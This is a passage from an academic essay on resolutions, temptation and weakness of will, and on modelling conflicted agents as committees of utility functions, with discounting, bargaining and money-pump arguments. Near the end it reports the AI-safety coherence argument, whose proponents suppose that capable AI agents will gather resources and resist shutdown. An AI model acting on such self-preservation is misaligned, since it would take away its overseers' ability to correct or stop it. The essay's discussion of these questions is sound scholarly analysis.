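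The condition also depends on when the plan ends. On Saturday, when it ends, Ruth regrets going to dinner. Twenty years later she might be glad she went, if she has forgotten the grant and the friend who invited her has died. Bratman needs a reason to go by her regret on Saturday rather than how she feels later. The end of the plan is a somewhat arbitrary time to judge from, especially for someone who is wondering whether the plan was too narrow.

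### Where the agent stands

Bratman's second argument draws on a question that Harry Frankfurt made famous. In 1971 Frankfurt described an addict who wants a drug but also wants not to act on that desire. He called the second want a second-order desire, because it is about another desire, and he thought it made the craving in some sense alien to the addict. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is just one more desire, so it is unclear why it should represent where the addict stands when the craving does not.

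Bratman argues that an attitude represents where a person stands if it helps to coordinate her thought and action over time. In his example, someone has a policy of drinking only one glass of wine at dinner because she likes to work afterwards. When offered a second glass, she values drinking it, just this once, more than refusing. Bratman understands valuing something as having a policy of treating it as a reason when one deliberates. But in this case, valuing the second glass is only a commitment about how to reason now, while the one-glass policy organises her evenings over months. The policy therefore better represents where she stands, and it can be rational for her to follow it.

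The argument works best for general policies, but Ruth's resolution concerns a single Friday. Sun, in *The Normative Power of Resolutions*, thinks a one-off resolution can represent a person's authentic point of view just as well as a policy can, but it does less to organise her life. Ruth's friendships may organise far more of her life than this grant does. If she has gone out with the same people every Friday for ten years, Bratman's criterion could favour going to dinner.

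### Leaving the question closed

Holton agrees with Bratman that resisting temptation can be rational, but he thinks the resolute person should avoid reopening the question at all, because temptation tends to change people's beliefs about what is best. He calls this judgement shift. Part of his evidence comes from experiments by Rachel Karniol and Dale Miller, described in Metapsychology's review of Holton's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*. Children could immediately have a sweet they liked less or wait for one they liked more. Those who had thought the two sweets nearly as good as each other, and were then strongly tempted to stop waiting, tended to think less of the one they had preferred.

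As Liberman explains, Holton thinks that people's judgements shift because they foresee that they are likely to give in. People find it uncomfortable to believe both that they will go to dinner and that they shouldn't, and the easiest remedy is to stop believing that they shouldn't. Simon and colleagues found a similar shift in their students, whose assessments moved towards the verdict they were going to give.

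Once Ruth judges that dinner would be better, her judgement can't help her resist it. Holton therefore defines a resolution as an intention to do something and a second intention not to let the first be deflected. If Ruth has resolved to work, she doesn't ask herself on Friday what to do or even what would be best. Asking would change her judgement, but she hasn't asked, so she can keep her resolution without acting against what she believes. A habit of not reopening such questions may serve her well in general.

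On this account, a person who has resisted has not considered the alternative and rejected it, so the account doesn't meet Ainslie's standard that a resolution should survive re-examination. It also doesn't help Ruth if she has already reopened the question. *Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) proposes that she treat her change of mind as a disagreement with her past self. Suppose she decided on ten earlier Fridays that an evening off would help her work, and later thought she had been wrong about eight of them. Then she has good reason to doubt the same judgement today. But if she still agrees with everything she believed on Monday and only craves dinner more, she has no disagreement to learn from.

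### Whether a second intention helps

If the desire for dinner can overcome Ruth's intention to work, couldn't it also overcome her intention not to reconsider? Liberman argues that it will press equally hard on both. She assumes that temptation makes it look as if there is a reason to do the tempting thing. She also assumes that a reason to achieve something gives a rational person an equally strong reason to take the only rationally permissible means to it. Her argument then has four steps:

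1. Ruth seems to have a reason to go to dinner.
2. She can't rationally go without intending to, so she seems to have an equally strong reason to intend to go.
3. She can't rationally intend to go while she also intends to stay in, so she seems to have an equally strong reason to reconsider staying in.
4. She can't rationally reconsider while she intends not to, so she seems to have an equally strong reason to reconsider that intention too.

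If so, adding a second intention achieves nothing. Liberman would replace the second intention with a desire not to reconsider. People are irrational if they intend to do something they believe they shouldn't, but not if they only desire it, so the argument doesn't apply to desires. Ruth might also want to be the sort of person who carries out her plans, and the thought of dinner gives her no reason to stop wanting that.

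Bruxvoort (2023), in *Resolution and Resolve*, doubts that a desire will do any better, because temptation usually overwhelms competing desires and a tempted person can't impartially weigh her wish to be effective. Being effective also doesn't require keeping every resolution. Runners who follow a training plan obsessively, for example, tend to get injured or burn out. Bruxvoort thinks the most rational way to resist temptation is to develop a character that isn't tempted. That may be sound long-term advice, but Ruth can't develop such a character by six o'clock.

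A defender of Holton can accept every step of Liberman's argument, because it shows only that Ruth will seem to have a reason to reconsider, not that she will reconsider. Holton compares willpower to a skill that people strengthen with practice, and someone with this skill might notice the thought of dinner without weighing it. Whether people can do this reliably is an empirical question. Holton also says that willpower tires, but this part of his account has lost much of its support since the large replications of the depletion experiments.

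### Resolutions as reasons

Another way to defend Ruth is to say that her judgement on Friday is simply mistaken, because it leaves out the fact that she resolved to work. Bales and Handfield (2021), in *Resolutions provide reasons*, argue that a resolution gives a person a reason to act on it if she formed it rationally and it is still rational for her to retain it. The last scores Ruth gave on Friday were 10 for dinner and 9 for work. If her resolution adds 2 to the score for work, she should stay at home. (Bales and Handfield actually think that a resolution changes how much her other reasons should count, so adding it to the total is a simplification.)

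Bales and Handfield's main argument is that people do better by their own standards if their resolutions move them. If rational people tend to succeed more often than irrational ones, then a person's success, when luck doesn't explain it, is some evidence that she is rational and that what moves her really is a reason. Bales and Handfield say only that this shifts the burden of proof. They avoid Gauthier's stronger claim that the norms of rationality are those it would be rational to choose, because one would already need some norms to make that choice.

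Many philosophers reject the view because it seems to let people create reasons out of nothing, an objection they call bootstrapping. For example, it seems to imply that if Ruth resolved to stab herself in the hand, she would have a reason to do it. Bales and Handfield reply that she could not rationally form such a resolution, so it would give her no reason. In a harder case, someone choosing between two equally good jobs resolves to take the first, to avoid a weekend of indecision. The second employer then offers slightly more money. It would be odd if her resolution obliged her to turn down what is now the better job. Bales and Handfield answer that the new offer makes it rational to drop a resolution on which so little depended.

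Given this reply, much depends on when it is rational to retain a resolution, a question Bales and Handfield don't try to settle in general. The dispute is about whether Ruth should retain hers on Friday. If she should, the extra reason adds little because she already has an answer, and if she shouldn't, the resolution gives her no reason at all.

Sun compares resolutions to promises. A promise lets other people rely on what someone will do, and a resolution lets Ruth rely on herself. For example, she arranges a walk on Sunday because she expects to have finished by then. Sun thinks this also explains why a single lapse can be irrational. The benefits of being able to plan can't explain it, since one dinner won't destroy Ruth's ability to pursue long projects.

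Liberman mentions a well-known difficulty with promises to oneself. A person who has received a promise can release the one who made it. If Ruth promised herself that she would work, she can release herself on Friday, exactly when she needs the promise to hold. One could say that only Ruth on Monday can release her, but on Friday nobody can ask her earlier self to do so.

### Which preferences set the standard

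Thoma suspects that most of these arguments mistakenly assume that we should judge what it is rational for a person to do at a given moment by what she prefers then. Rational choice theorists often assume this without arguing for it. If they are right, we should judge what Ruth does on Friday by her preference for dinner, and neither a two-tier account nor an appeal to cooperation between her past and future selves can show that she should work.

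Suppose instead that her preferences can misrepresent what she cares about. If what she cares about has stayed the same all week, and going to dinner would serve it badly, then it is rational for her to work because working serves it best, and we need no special theory of resolutions to explain why. If what she cares about has itself changed by Friday and will change back on Saturday, the original puzzle returns. Thoma thinks we can make better sense of temptation if we give up the assumption that preferences can't misrepresent what an agent cares about. Bruxvoort also sees no reason for philosophers to adopt this assumption uncritically from economics.

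This is a good diagnosis of the puzzle, but it doesn't specify the deeper standard. Ruth can't find it by asking herself on Friday what she really cares about, since her answer may have shifted along with her preferences. Regret and long-standing policies may be signs of it, so Bratman's arguments could still serve as evidence of what she cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) likewise limits its discussion to people who have lasting concerns that their choices can serve badly. For someone whose concerns changed completely every few days, inconsistent choices might be inevitable.

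### Breaking a resolution without revising it

All these accounts suppose that a person who gives in has changed her mind, or at least considered it. In *How Temptation Works*, Schwenkler (2024) argues that people often break resolutions while keeping the intention. He imagines deciding to finish a section of a paper before teaching at noon. He gets coffee, answers emails, reads a chapter that might be relevant, reformats his bibliography and stares out of the window. By noon he has written a paragraph and a footnote. He never decided not to write, and each thing he did seemed compatible with writing.

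Such cases are possible because a decision like "write this morning" doesn't settle exactly what counts as carrying it out. The same goes for many decisions not to do something. Someone who has resolved not to drink on weekdays may tell himself that one small glass isn't really drinking. This isn't akrasia as philosophers usually define it, since at each moment he thinks what he is doing is fine.

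If Ruth turns down dinner but then spends the evening tidying her desk, she has followed Holton's advice not to reopen the question, yet she has not worked on the application. Knowing that her resolution outweighs dinner does not help her either. Schwenkler thinks resisting this kind of temptation takes practical wisdom, the ability to see what a decision requires in the circumstances. A more specific resolution, such as to draft the budget section by eight o'clock, would presumably also leave less room for this kind of temptation.

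### When revising is rational

Someone who takes resolutions seriously can be too slow to give them up. Schwenkler would be mad to go on writing during a family emergency, and in Bales and Handfield's example, a person who has resolved to go jogging should drop the resolution if she breaks both legs. Neither resolution was meant to withstand such events. Sun suggests, as a rule of thumb, that people shouldn't reconsider a resolution because of the circumstances they made it to guard against, but may reconsider it for other reasons.

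The rule gives the wrong answer when a person foresaw the kind of temptation but not its strength. A marathon runner who resolves to ignore the pain expects her legs to hurt. If the pain is far worse than she expected, she may have injured herself, and she should stop. Holton makes a similar allowance for contrary desires that turn out much stronger than a person imagined. People tend to underestimate cravings they don't yet feel, so many resolutions will be harder to keep than expected. A strong craving is therefore sometimes evidence that the resolution was a mistake, but a person would also feel one if the resolution were good.

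Resolutions can also be wrong from the start. In *Rational Capacities, Resolve, and Weakness of Will*, Cohen and Handfield (2010) describe Rosemary, who believes on religious and moral grounds that she should not have an abortion, decides to have one anyway, and then changes her mind at the clinic for fear of the pain. They count her as weak-willed twice, first for deciding against her own judgement and then for failing to keep to the decision. Yet she ends up doing what she judged best all along. Even if resolve is a rational capacity, as they argue, it can keep a person to a decision that she should abandon by her own judgement.

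A person's considered judgement may be mistaken too. Cohen and Handfield also describe Nomy Arpaly's example of Emily, who believes that she ought to stay in graduate school but grows sad and restless and eventually leaves. Arpaly thinks that Emily acts rationally, because her feelings respond to good reasons for leaving that she missed when deliberating. Ruth's wish for company could also be a response to good reasons if she has spent every evening for two months at her desk. To find out, she would have to consider how she has been living, which her resolution was meant to stop her from doing on Friday evening. She could do it on Sunday instead, when nobody is waiting for her at a restaurant.

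## Modelling a conflicted agent as a group of utility functions

So far, we have modelled Ruth as one agent whose preferences change. We could instead give her two utility functions at once, one for progress on the grant and one for company, and add a rule that turns them into choices. Each function belongs to a subagent, which may be a real part of Ruth or only a modelling device. Most of the model's predictions depend on the rule.

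### Keeping whichever pizza one has

Groups of utility functions describe incomplete preferences especially well. A person's preferences are incomplete if, for some pair of options, she neither prefers one nor finds them equally good. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI researcher John Wentworth gives the example of someone who prefers any topping to plain cheese pizza, and prefers pepperoni and mushroom together to either alone. If he has only one of the two toppings, he won't trade it for the other.

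This differs from indifference, because an indifferent person would trade in either direction as long as it cost nothing. The difference matters when someone sweetens the offer. An indifferent person would give up pepperoni for mushroom and a dollar, but this person may refuse that too. If he does, no utility function fits him. Mushroom would need the same number as pepperoni, and so would mushroom with a dollar, although he prefers having the dollar. (If nobody ever sweetens an offer, a function can give cheese 0, either topping 1 and both toppings 2, provided that he keeps what he has whenever the numbers tie.)

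He behaves like a committee of two that has to agree on every trade:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second member | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The committee prefers *x* to *y* if no member ranks *x* lower and at least one ranks it higher:

*x* ≻ *y* if and only if *u*ᵢ(*x*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*y*) for every *i*, and *u*ⱼ(*x*) > *u*ⱼ(*y*) for at least one *j*

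Trading pepperoni for mushroom lowers the first member's utility from 1 to 0, so the first member vetoes it. If a dollar adds 0.1 to each member's utility, the first member still vetoes trading pepperoni for mushroom plus a dollar. Wentworth argues that such a committee can represent any preferences without cycles. If there are finitely many options, a finite committee is enough. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension of the preferences, which is 2 for the pizzas.

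Wentworth leaves out gambles, but economists had already studied agents whose preferences over gambles satisfy every axiom of expected utility except completeness. Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that, under roughly these conditions, some function *u* still has *u*(*x*) > *u*(*y*) whenever the agent prefers *x* to *y*. But *u*(*x*) can also be higher than *u*(*y*) when the agent has no preference between them. For example, if the agent has no preference between pepperoni and mushroom, the function could rank either one higher, and both rankings would be wrong.

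Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, avoid this by using a whole set of utility functions, *U*. For any two gambles *p* and *q*, the agent finds *p* at least as good as *q* if and only if

E_p[*u*] ≥ E_q[*u*] for every *u* in *U*

where E_p[*u*] is the expected value of *u* under the gamble *p*. Their theorem requires the prizes to form what mathematicians call a compact metric space, and any finite list of prizes does.

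The set *U* is unique only in a limited sense. Suppose the pizza committee gains a third member, whose utility is the sum of the other two members' utilities. This member never vetoes a trade that the other two accept, so the committee's preferences stay the same. We therefore can't infer the number of members from the committee's preferences.

### The order of offers

If a committee must agree unanimously to each trade, the order in which it receives offers can affect what it ends up with. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John and David share a pizza and trade it for another only if both prefer the new one.

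| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Suppose John and David have a cheese pizza, and someone offers them anchovy and then pepperoni. They accept the anchovy, but David vetoes the pepperoni because his utility would fall from 3 to 2. If the pepperoni comes first, they accept it, and then John vetoes the anchovy because his utility would fall from 3 to 1.

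An agent's path can also affect its choices through something an observer can't see. Wentworth imagines someone who prefers New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. One can describe this by treating "New York after Washington" and "New York after Philadelphia" as different states. In his main example, two financial markets with the same prices today may hold different portfolios because earlier trades made different traders rich.

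We can apply this to Ruth by treating her current plan like the pizza she already has. As before, work scores 9 for progress and 0 for company, and dinner scores 2 and 6. If she has planned to work, switching to dinner would lower progress from 9 to 2, so she keeps her plan. If she had accepted dinner first, switching to work would lower company from 6 to 0, so she would keep that plan. Because unanimity lets a single disadvantage block a switch, it gives her plans some of the stability that Bratman attributes to intentions. This is almost the reverse of Cariani's rule, under which one large advantage is enough to reopen a decision.

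This can't explain why Ruth went to dinner, because she would have stayed at home if her two functions had stayed the same and each had a veto. Wentworth suggested in 2019 that human behaviour approximates the choices of such a committee in most situations, but people who abandon a plan under temptation don't fit that description. In the discussion of his essay, a reader proposed that only subagents strong enough to block a particular decision have a veto over it. Ruth could then go out if her grant function lost its veto on Friday, but we would still need to explain why it did. Wentworth has since withdrawn his defence of such committees for a different reason, because the members could all gain by agreeing in advance to waive some vetoes.

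### Adding the utilities

A group that adds up its members' utilities doesn't get stuck in this way. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under certain conditions, a group has to add them. Suppose every member's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, the group's preferences do too, and the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. The group's utility function must then be

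*U*(*x*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*u*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*) + a constant

If the group also prefers whatever all its members prefer, we can choose weights *w*ᵢ that are never negative and not all zero.

The indifference condition means that the group's utility depends only on the members' utilities. For each member and for the group, the utility of a coin toss between two outcomes is the average of the two outcomes' utilities. The group's utility must therefore be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, because only a weighted sum always preserves such averages.

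If progress has a weight of 1 and company has a weight of *w*, work is worth 9 to Ruth and dinner is worth 2 + 6*w*, so she goes out if *w* is above 7/6. The theorem doesn't specify *w*. Because the unit of utility is arbitrary, doubling all the scores for company and halving *w* wouldn't change her choices.

Once the weights are fixed, Ruth chooses exactly as someone with a single utility function would. But if the weight of company rises from 1 on Monday to 1.2 on Friday, dinner becomes worth 9.2 and she changes her mind. This describes her reversal but doesn't explain it, because we still don't know why the weight rose.

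In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond raised an objection about fairness. Suppose two people both want a prize that only one can have, and for each of them winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum is 1 whether we give the prize to the first person, give it to the second, or toss a coin. Many people think tossing a coin is better because it is fairer. But a group that prefers the toss to either certain outcome violates independence, so it has no utility function of Harsanyi's kind.

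### Patient and impatient subagents

Adding utilities can cause a preference reversal even if the weights never change. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) study groups, either of people or of motives within one person, whose members all discount the future exponentially but at different rates. Suppose two subagents have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 per period, enjoy rewards equally when they arrive, and have equal weight. The table shows how they value 10 now against 14 one period later, and the same choice one period in advance.

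| | 10 now | 14 in one period | 10 in one period | 14 in two periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient (0.9) | 10 | 12.6 | 9 | 11.34 |
| Impatient (0.5) | 10 | 7 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Average | 10 | 9.8 | 7.0 | 7.42 |

Although the patient subagent always prefers the 14 and the impatient one always prefers the 10, the group prefers the 14 in advance and the 10 when it is available at once. Delay shrinks the impatient subagent's utilities more than the patient one's, so they affect the average less when the group compares the options in advance. The group discounts by a factor of 0.7 over the first period, 0.76 over the second and 0.81 over the third, and the factor keeps rising towards 0.9.

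Averages like this can produce the discount functions that psychologists and economists use for single people. Jackson and Yariv show that if the subagents' discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight of a reward after a delay *t* is

∫₀¹ δ^*t* dδ = 1/(1 + *t*)

This is Mazur's hyperbola with *k* = 1. Two subagents are enough to produce the quasi-hyperbolic function. One values only immediate rewards, much like Thaler and Shefrin's doer, and the other discounts exponentially. If both value immediate rewards equally, β is the weight of the exponential discounter.

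The group could avoid reversals by using a constant compromise discount factor, such as 0.7, but it would then sometimes turn down a change that both subagents want. Suppose the change brings 4.8 more now, 14 less in one period and 10 more in two. Its value is 4.8 − 12.6 + 8.1 = 0.3 to the patient subagent and 4.8 − 7 + 2.5 = 0.3 to the impatient one. At a discount factor of 0.7 it is worth 4.8 − 9.8 + 4.9 = −0.1, so the group refuses.

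Jackson and Yariv prove that any such compromise fails under these conditions:

- Every member discounts exponentially, and all of them evaluate the same stream of consumption.
- The members' and the group's utility functions are smooth (twice continuously differentiable), and more consumption is always better for each member.
- The group prefers whatever all its members prefer.
- The group ranks two streams the same way whenever they begin, and ignores periods in which they are identical.

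The group's discount factor must then equal that of one of its members. If members with the same discount factor also enjoy consumption in the same way, the group has one member's preferences. The proof needs consumption streams over several periods, because with only two periods the group can use the average discount factor and still respect everything its members agree on.

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that this definition of consistency is too demanding. A group can always carry out its plans if, every period, it multiplies each member's weight by that member's discount factor and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. In the example, the subagents start with weights of 0.5 each, and one period later the patient one has about 0.64 and the impatient one about 0.36. The 14 is then worth 10.6 to the group, so the group waits as planned. But staying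 consistent this way means that the impatient subagent loses nearly all its influence, since the patient one has 99.7 per cent of the weight after ten periods.

Whether the weights should change depends on the group. Millner and Heal imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who each inherit half of a fortune at 60. Ada spends hers quickly while Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner who still gave them equal weight would give some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Most people would think that unfair, so in this case the weights should change. But if successive generations decide how much of a country's oil to extract, each will probably weigh its own members' views afresh.

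Ruth's motives seem more like the generations in this respect. Her craving for company returns every Friday, and going out one week doesn't reduce its influence the next. If so, constant weights describe her better, and she will be inconsistent.

Jackson and Yariv also ran experiments in which people chose payments for others who had different discount factors. About three quarters of the choosers were biased towards the present, and fewer than 2 per cent were time consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition. Millner and Heal object that nobody got to reconsider a choice later. Experiments that ask people about near and distant rewards on the same day have the same weakness.

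### Voting, bargaining and taking turns

A group could also decide by majority vote. Jackson and Yariv give an example with three voters whose discount factors are 0, 0.5 and 1. With numbers filled in, the voters choose between three streams of consumption over three periods:

| Stream | Value at 0 | Value at 0.5 | Value at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| B: 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
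| C: 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

The first and third voters prefer B to A, the first and second prefer C to B, and the second and third prefer A to C. A person whose motives had these preferences could keep revising her plan forever, with a majority of them favouring each revision, even though neither the world nor her motives had changed. Jackson and Yariv prove that, unless the available streams are restricted, such cycles exist whenever no majority shares the same discount factor, so the voter in the middle does not always settle the matter.

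Bargaining works differently again. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that two bargainers should choose the option that maximises

[*u*₁(*x*) − *d*₁] × [*u*₂(*x*) − *d*₂]

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are what they would get without an agreement. Suppose Ruth is deciding how often to go out on Fridays, and that if she can't decide, she wavers all evening and gets 0 for both progress and company. If she goes out on a share *s* of Fridays, she averages 9 − 7*s* for progress and 6*s* for company. The sum is 9 − *s*, so adding the scores with equal weights tells her never to go out. Nash's product, 6*s*(9 − 7*s*), is highest when *s* is 9/14, so she goes out on about 64 per cent of Fridays.

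Doubling the scores for company doesn't change the Nash product's answer, whereas it would make the sum favour dinner every Friday. The Nash product therefore doesn't need the two motives to be measured on a common scale. But it ranks a 64 per cent chance of dinner above both certain work and certain dinner, which no expected utility function can do.

The result also depends on what happens without an agreement. If Ruth's friends are already at the door on Friday and she will go with them unless she decides otherwise, *d*₁ is 2 and *d*₂ is 6. No policy gives her more than 6 for company, so no alternative is better than dinner for one motive without being worse for the other, and she goes to dinner. Her choice can therefore change between Monday and Friday because the default changes, even if both utility functions stay the same.

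Finally, the subagents could take turns, with one utility function determining everything Ruth does at a given time. She would look coherent at any moment, but she might undo in the evening what she had done in the afternoon. If she skips seeing friends on Thursday to write a draft, then misses the deadline because she goes out on Friday, she has lost an evening with them without getting the grant. Holton's Yuri, who vows to stay with whichever woman he is with, has the same problem.

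In *Coalitional agency*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2024) proposes treating an agent's goals as subagents that bargain with one another. He assumes that the goals act like agents that understand their situation and try to preserve themselves. He also assumes that the agent has a higher-level goal of making its other goals more systematic, that this goal takes part in the bargaining, and that outside incentives affect how strong each goal's position is but don't dominate.

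Ngo wants to explain how aims change as an agent learns. For example, a medieval believer's main goal might be to get his soul into heaven. If he came to think that souls and heaven don't exist, he could drop the goal or replace it with a related one, such as avoiding torture while he is alive. Pressure to be systematic favours dropping it, while the goal's bargaining position favours keeping something like it. Ngo concludes that early goals can still influence much more sophisticated later ones. He is mainly concerned with future AI systems, but he also applies the idea to people, companies and countries.

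Ngo acknowledges that it is unclear what would make an agreement between subagents binding. A later self may find that an earlier one was badly mistaken, and nobody enforces the agreement. Ngo's tentative answer is that an agent who breaks her past commitments has little reason to expect her future self to keep the ones she makes now. This resembles Ainslie's account of personal rules and has the same weakness, since Ruth can always say that this Friday is an exception.

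Ngo calls the proposal speculative and vague, and it doesn't yet specify a bargaining rule that one could apply to Ruth. According to *Hierarchical Agency*, we still lack a good mathematical theory of agents made up of other agents. A theory in which the parts vote and produce a contract is not enough, because a contract isn't an agent that could be part of a larger agent.

### Whether the subagents are real

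All these models have two possible readings. On the representational reading, a group of utility functions is only a compact description of someone's choices, as a single utility function is in von Neumann and Morgenstern's approach. On the psychological reading, the person really has parts that want different things. Wentworth's theorem is about choices, but he also bets that a complete scan of a human brain would show several systems pursuing different aims and negotiating with each other.

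Kaj Sotala's essay series *Multiagent Models of Mind* takes the psychological reading further by dividing the brain into subsystems that communicate partly through a "global workspace", which makes information conscious by broadcasting it widely. In the opening essay, *Sequence introduction*, Sotala calls the usual picture of a person as one agent with beliefs and goals a useful simplification that doesn't quite match reality. Sotala also allows for a weaker view, in which the "parts" are different sets of beliefs that a single system uses one at a time.

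Incomplete preferences alone don't support the psychological reading. Ruth might be unable to rank two jobs because she knows too little about them, because she hasn't had time to compare them, or because she has compared them carefully and found that neither salary nor interest decides between them. A committee can represent her preferences in all three cases, so such a representation is no evidence that she contains one. And since adding members to a committee needn't change its choices, we can't infer from those choices which parts she has.

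The same problem arises with discounting. A group of exponential discounters with evenly spread discount factors values every stream of rewards exactly like a single hyperbolic discounter with a *k* of 1. Ruth's reversals on Fridays are therefore compatible with both. Jackson and Yariv cite brain studies suggesting that people process several motives in parallel and that delay affects these motives differently. These studies are more relevant than choices alone, but a motive can have its own mechanism in the brain and still lack the beliefs and strategy that each of Ngo's subagents has.

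Strategic behaviour would not settle the matter either. Suppose Ruth avoids her friends from Wednesday onwards so that they won't invite her out. This could be a subagent devoted to the grant protecting its influence over what she does on Friday, but a single planner who foresees her own change of preference, like the one Strotz described, would avoid them too.

Better evidence would be that Ruth's beliefs depend on which motive is active. If she reliably estimates that the application needs ten more hours when she is thinking about the grant, but only three when she is thinking about dinner, a model with one set of beliefs and one utility function will misdescribe her. Even this would not show that she has separate agents inside her, since it fits Sotala's weaker view equally well. Her estimates might also just shift towards whatever she is inclined to choose.

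## Whether an agent with conflicting preferences must lose by them

Wentworth gave up defending committees with vetoes because he came to think that their members were missing out on gains. A more general argument implies that any agent without a single utility function risks losing something by its own standards. Researchers in AI safety have discussed it for about fifteen years, mainly to predict what very capable artificial agents will be like. This coherence argument has two premises:

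1. If no expected utility function describes an agent, the agent is liable to follow dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently capable agents will not follow dominated strategies.

A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. One argument holds that sufficiently capable agents avoid dominated strategies, and that any agent that does so can be described by an expected utility function. People who accept this argument often add that such agents will probably gather resources and resist being shut down.

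The argument combines three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that someone might be able to exploit an agent by making it pay for a thing it could have kept for free. The second is that the agent might forgo gains without anyone taking anything from it. The third is that it might turn itself into a utility maximiser to avoid these losses, which doesn't follow from either of the first two claims.

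### What the theorems prove

Supporters often present the first premise as a theorem. The philosopher Elliott Thornley reviewed the results they cite and found that none establishes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and later ones by Savage and by Bolker and Jeffrey, show that a utility function describes any agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms. These theorems don't concern dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses. They show that a person whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, but they constrain only her beliefs, not her preferences.

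The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that an agent with conflicting preferences must lose by them. It shows that a policy for responding to observations is undominated only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities. However, it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

That leaves money-pump arguments, which depend on assumptions about how agents choose and so are not theorems. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses them to defend all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms as requirements of rationality, although he concedes that his argument for continuity is only almost a money pump. His arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume that preferences are complete, so all three depend on whether he can defend completeness.

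### Paying to switch and paying to switch back

The simplest money pump works on someone whose preference reverses over time. Suppose the hyperbolic discounter with a *k* of 0.2 owns a claim to a reward of 40 due on a certain day, and a trader owns a claim to a reward of 100 due ten days later.

| Days before the first reward | Value of the 40 | Value of the 100 | Trade | Price she pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
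| 5 | 20 | 25 | Gives the 40, gets the 100 | 4 |
| 0 | 40 | 33.3 | Gives the 100, gets the 40 | 6 |

She ends up with the 40 she started with, but has paid 10. On both days she would rather keep the 40 and pay nothing. If a new pair of rewards comes along every month, the trader can do this to her each time.

The pump works only if she is naive about her own future. If she foresees that she will pay 6 to swap back, she will refuse the first trade, because she would end up back with the 40 after paying 10 in total. Nobody then exploits her, but she forgoes the 100, even though five days ahead she preferred it and would have paid up to 5 for a swap that she couldn't reverse. A resolute chooser pays the 4 and keeps the 100, although on the day she would rather swap back.

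Remembering the first trade doesn't protect her. On the day, she can't recover the 4, and the 40 less a payment of 6 is worth 34 to her, still more than 33.3. She could adopt a rule against buying back what she has sold, but following it would require her to act against her present preference.

This pump doesn't support the axioms of expected utility, because her preferences may satisfy all of the axioms on each day. She loses money because her utility function changes between the two days. Gustafsson's arguments don't apply to her, since he holds the agent's preferences constant throughout each series of trades.

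### Paying to keep what one has

Gustafsson begins with an academic in 1955 who has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. He would prefer an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays a lot more. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one because it is more prestigious and pays only a little less, and he prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges him $20 for each swap, so after three swaps he has his original offer back and is $60 poorer.

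An academic who knew the dean's plan could work backwards from the last offer, take the assistant professorship and then stop. But the dean can defeat this foresight by making different offers:

1. Pay $20 and keep the full professorship, with no more offers.
2. If he refuses that, swap it for the associate professorship, with no more offers.
3. If he refuses that too, swap it for the assistant professorship.

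If he turns down all three offers, he keeps the full professorship for free. But he knows he would accept the third, because he prefers the assistant post to the full one. At the second offer he is therefore choosing between the associate post and the assistant post, and he would choose the associate post. At the first offer he is therefore choosing between the associate post and the full professorship less $20. He prefers the latter, so he pays $20 to keep the post he already has.

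Backward reasoning usually relies on the questionable assumption that an agent would keep trusting its own rationality even after an irrational choice. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* avoids this assumption with trades like these, where the choice backward reasoning recommends always ends the trading, so the academic needs to trust his later rationality only at points he could reach by choosing rationally.

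This is a strong argument against circular preferences, because the academic strictly prefers to accept each offer. It would apply to someone whose preferences followed the majority of his motives and formed a cycle, as in Jackson and Yariv's example of the three voters.

Preferences that violate independence can also cost an agent money. When Ruth's motives bargain by Nash's rule, she would rather leave Friday to a lottery with a 64 per cent chance of dinner than be certain of either dinner or work. Nash's product is about 17.4 for the lottery, 12 for certain dinner and 0 for certain work. So whichever one the lottery gives her, she would prefer to run it again, and someone could charge her a small fee each time.

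Ruth can prevent this by treating the first result as final. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (Jaffray, 2013) interprets such resolve as cooperation between a person's successive selves, and proposes versions of it that rule out money pumps while keeping the computation manageable. But Ruth, like the resolute discounter, then has to act against her preference at the time.

### A gap between two preferences

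Suppose a woman owns a Fabergé egg and has a dollar to go with it. Call this A+, and call the egg without the dollar A. A trader has found her long-lost wedding album, B. She prefers A+ to A, but has no preference between the album and either of them. The trader makes two offers:

1. The album for the egg and the dollar (A+ to B).
2. The egg, without the dollar, for the album (B to A).

She may accept both, since neither gives her something she likes less than what she has. But she then owns the egg without the dollar, when she could have kept the egg and the dollar. If she decides on each offer by tossing a coin, this will happen a quarter of the time.

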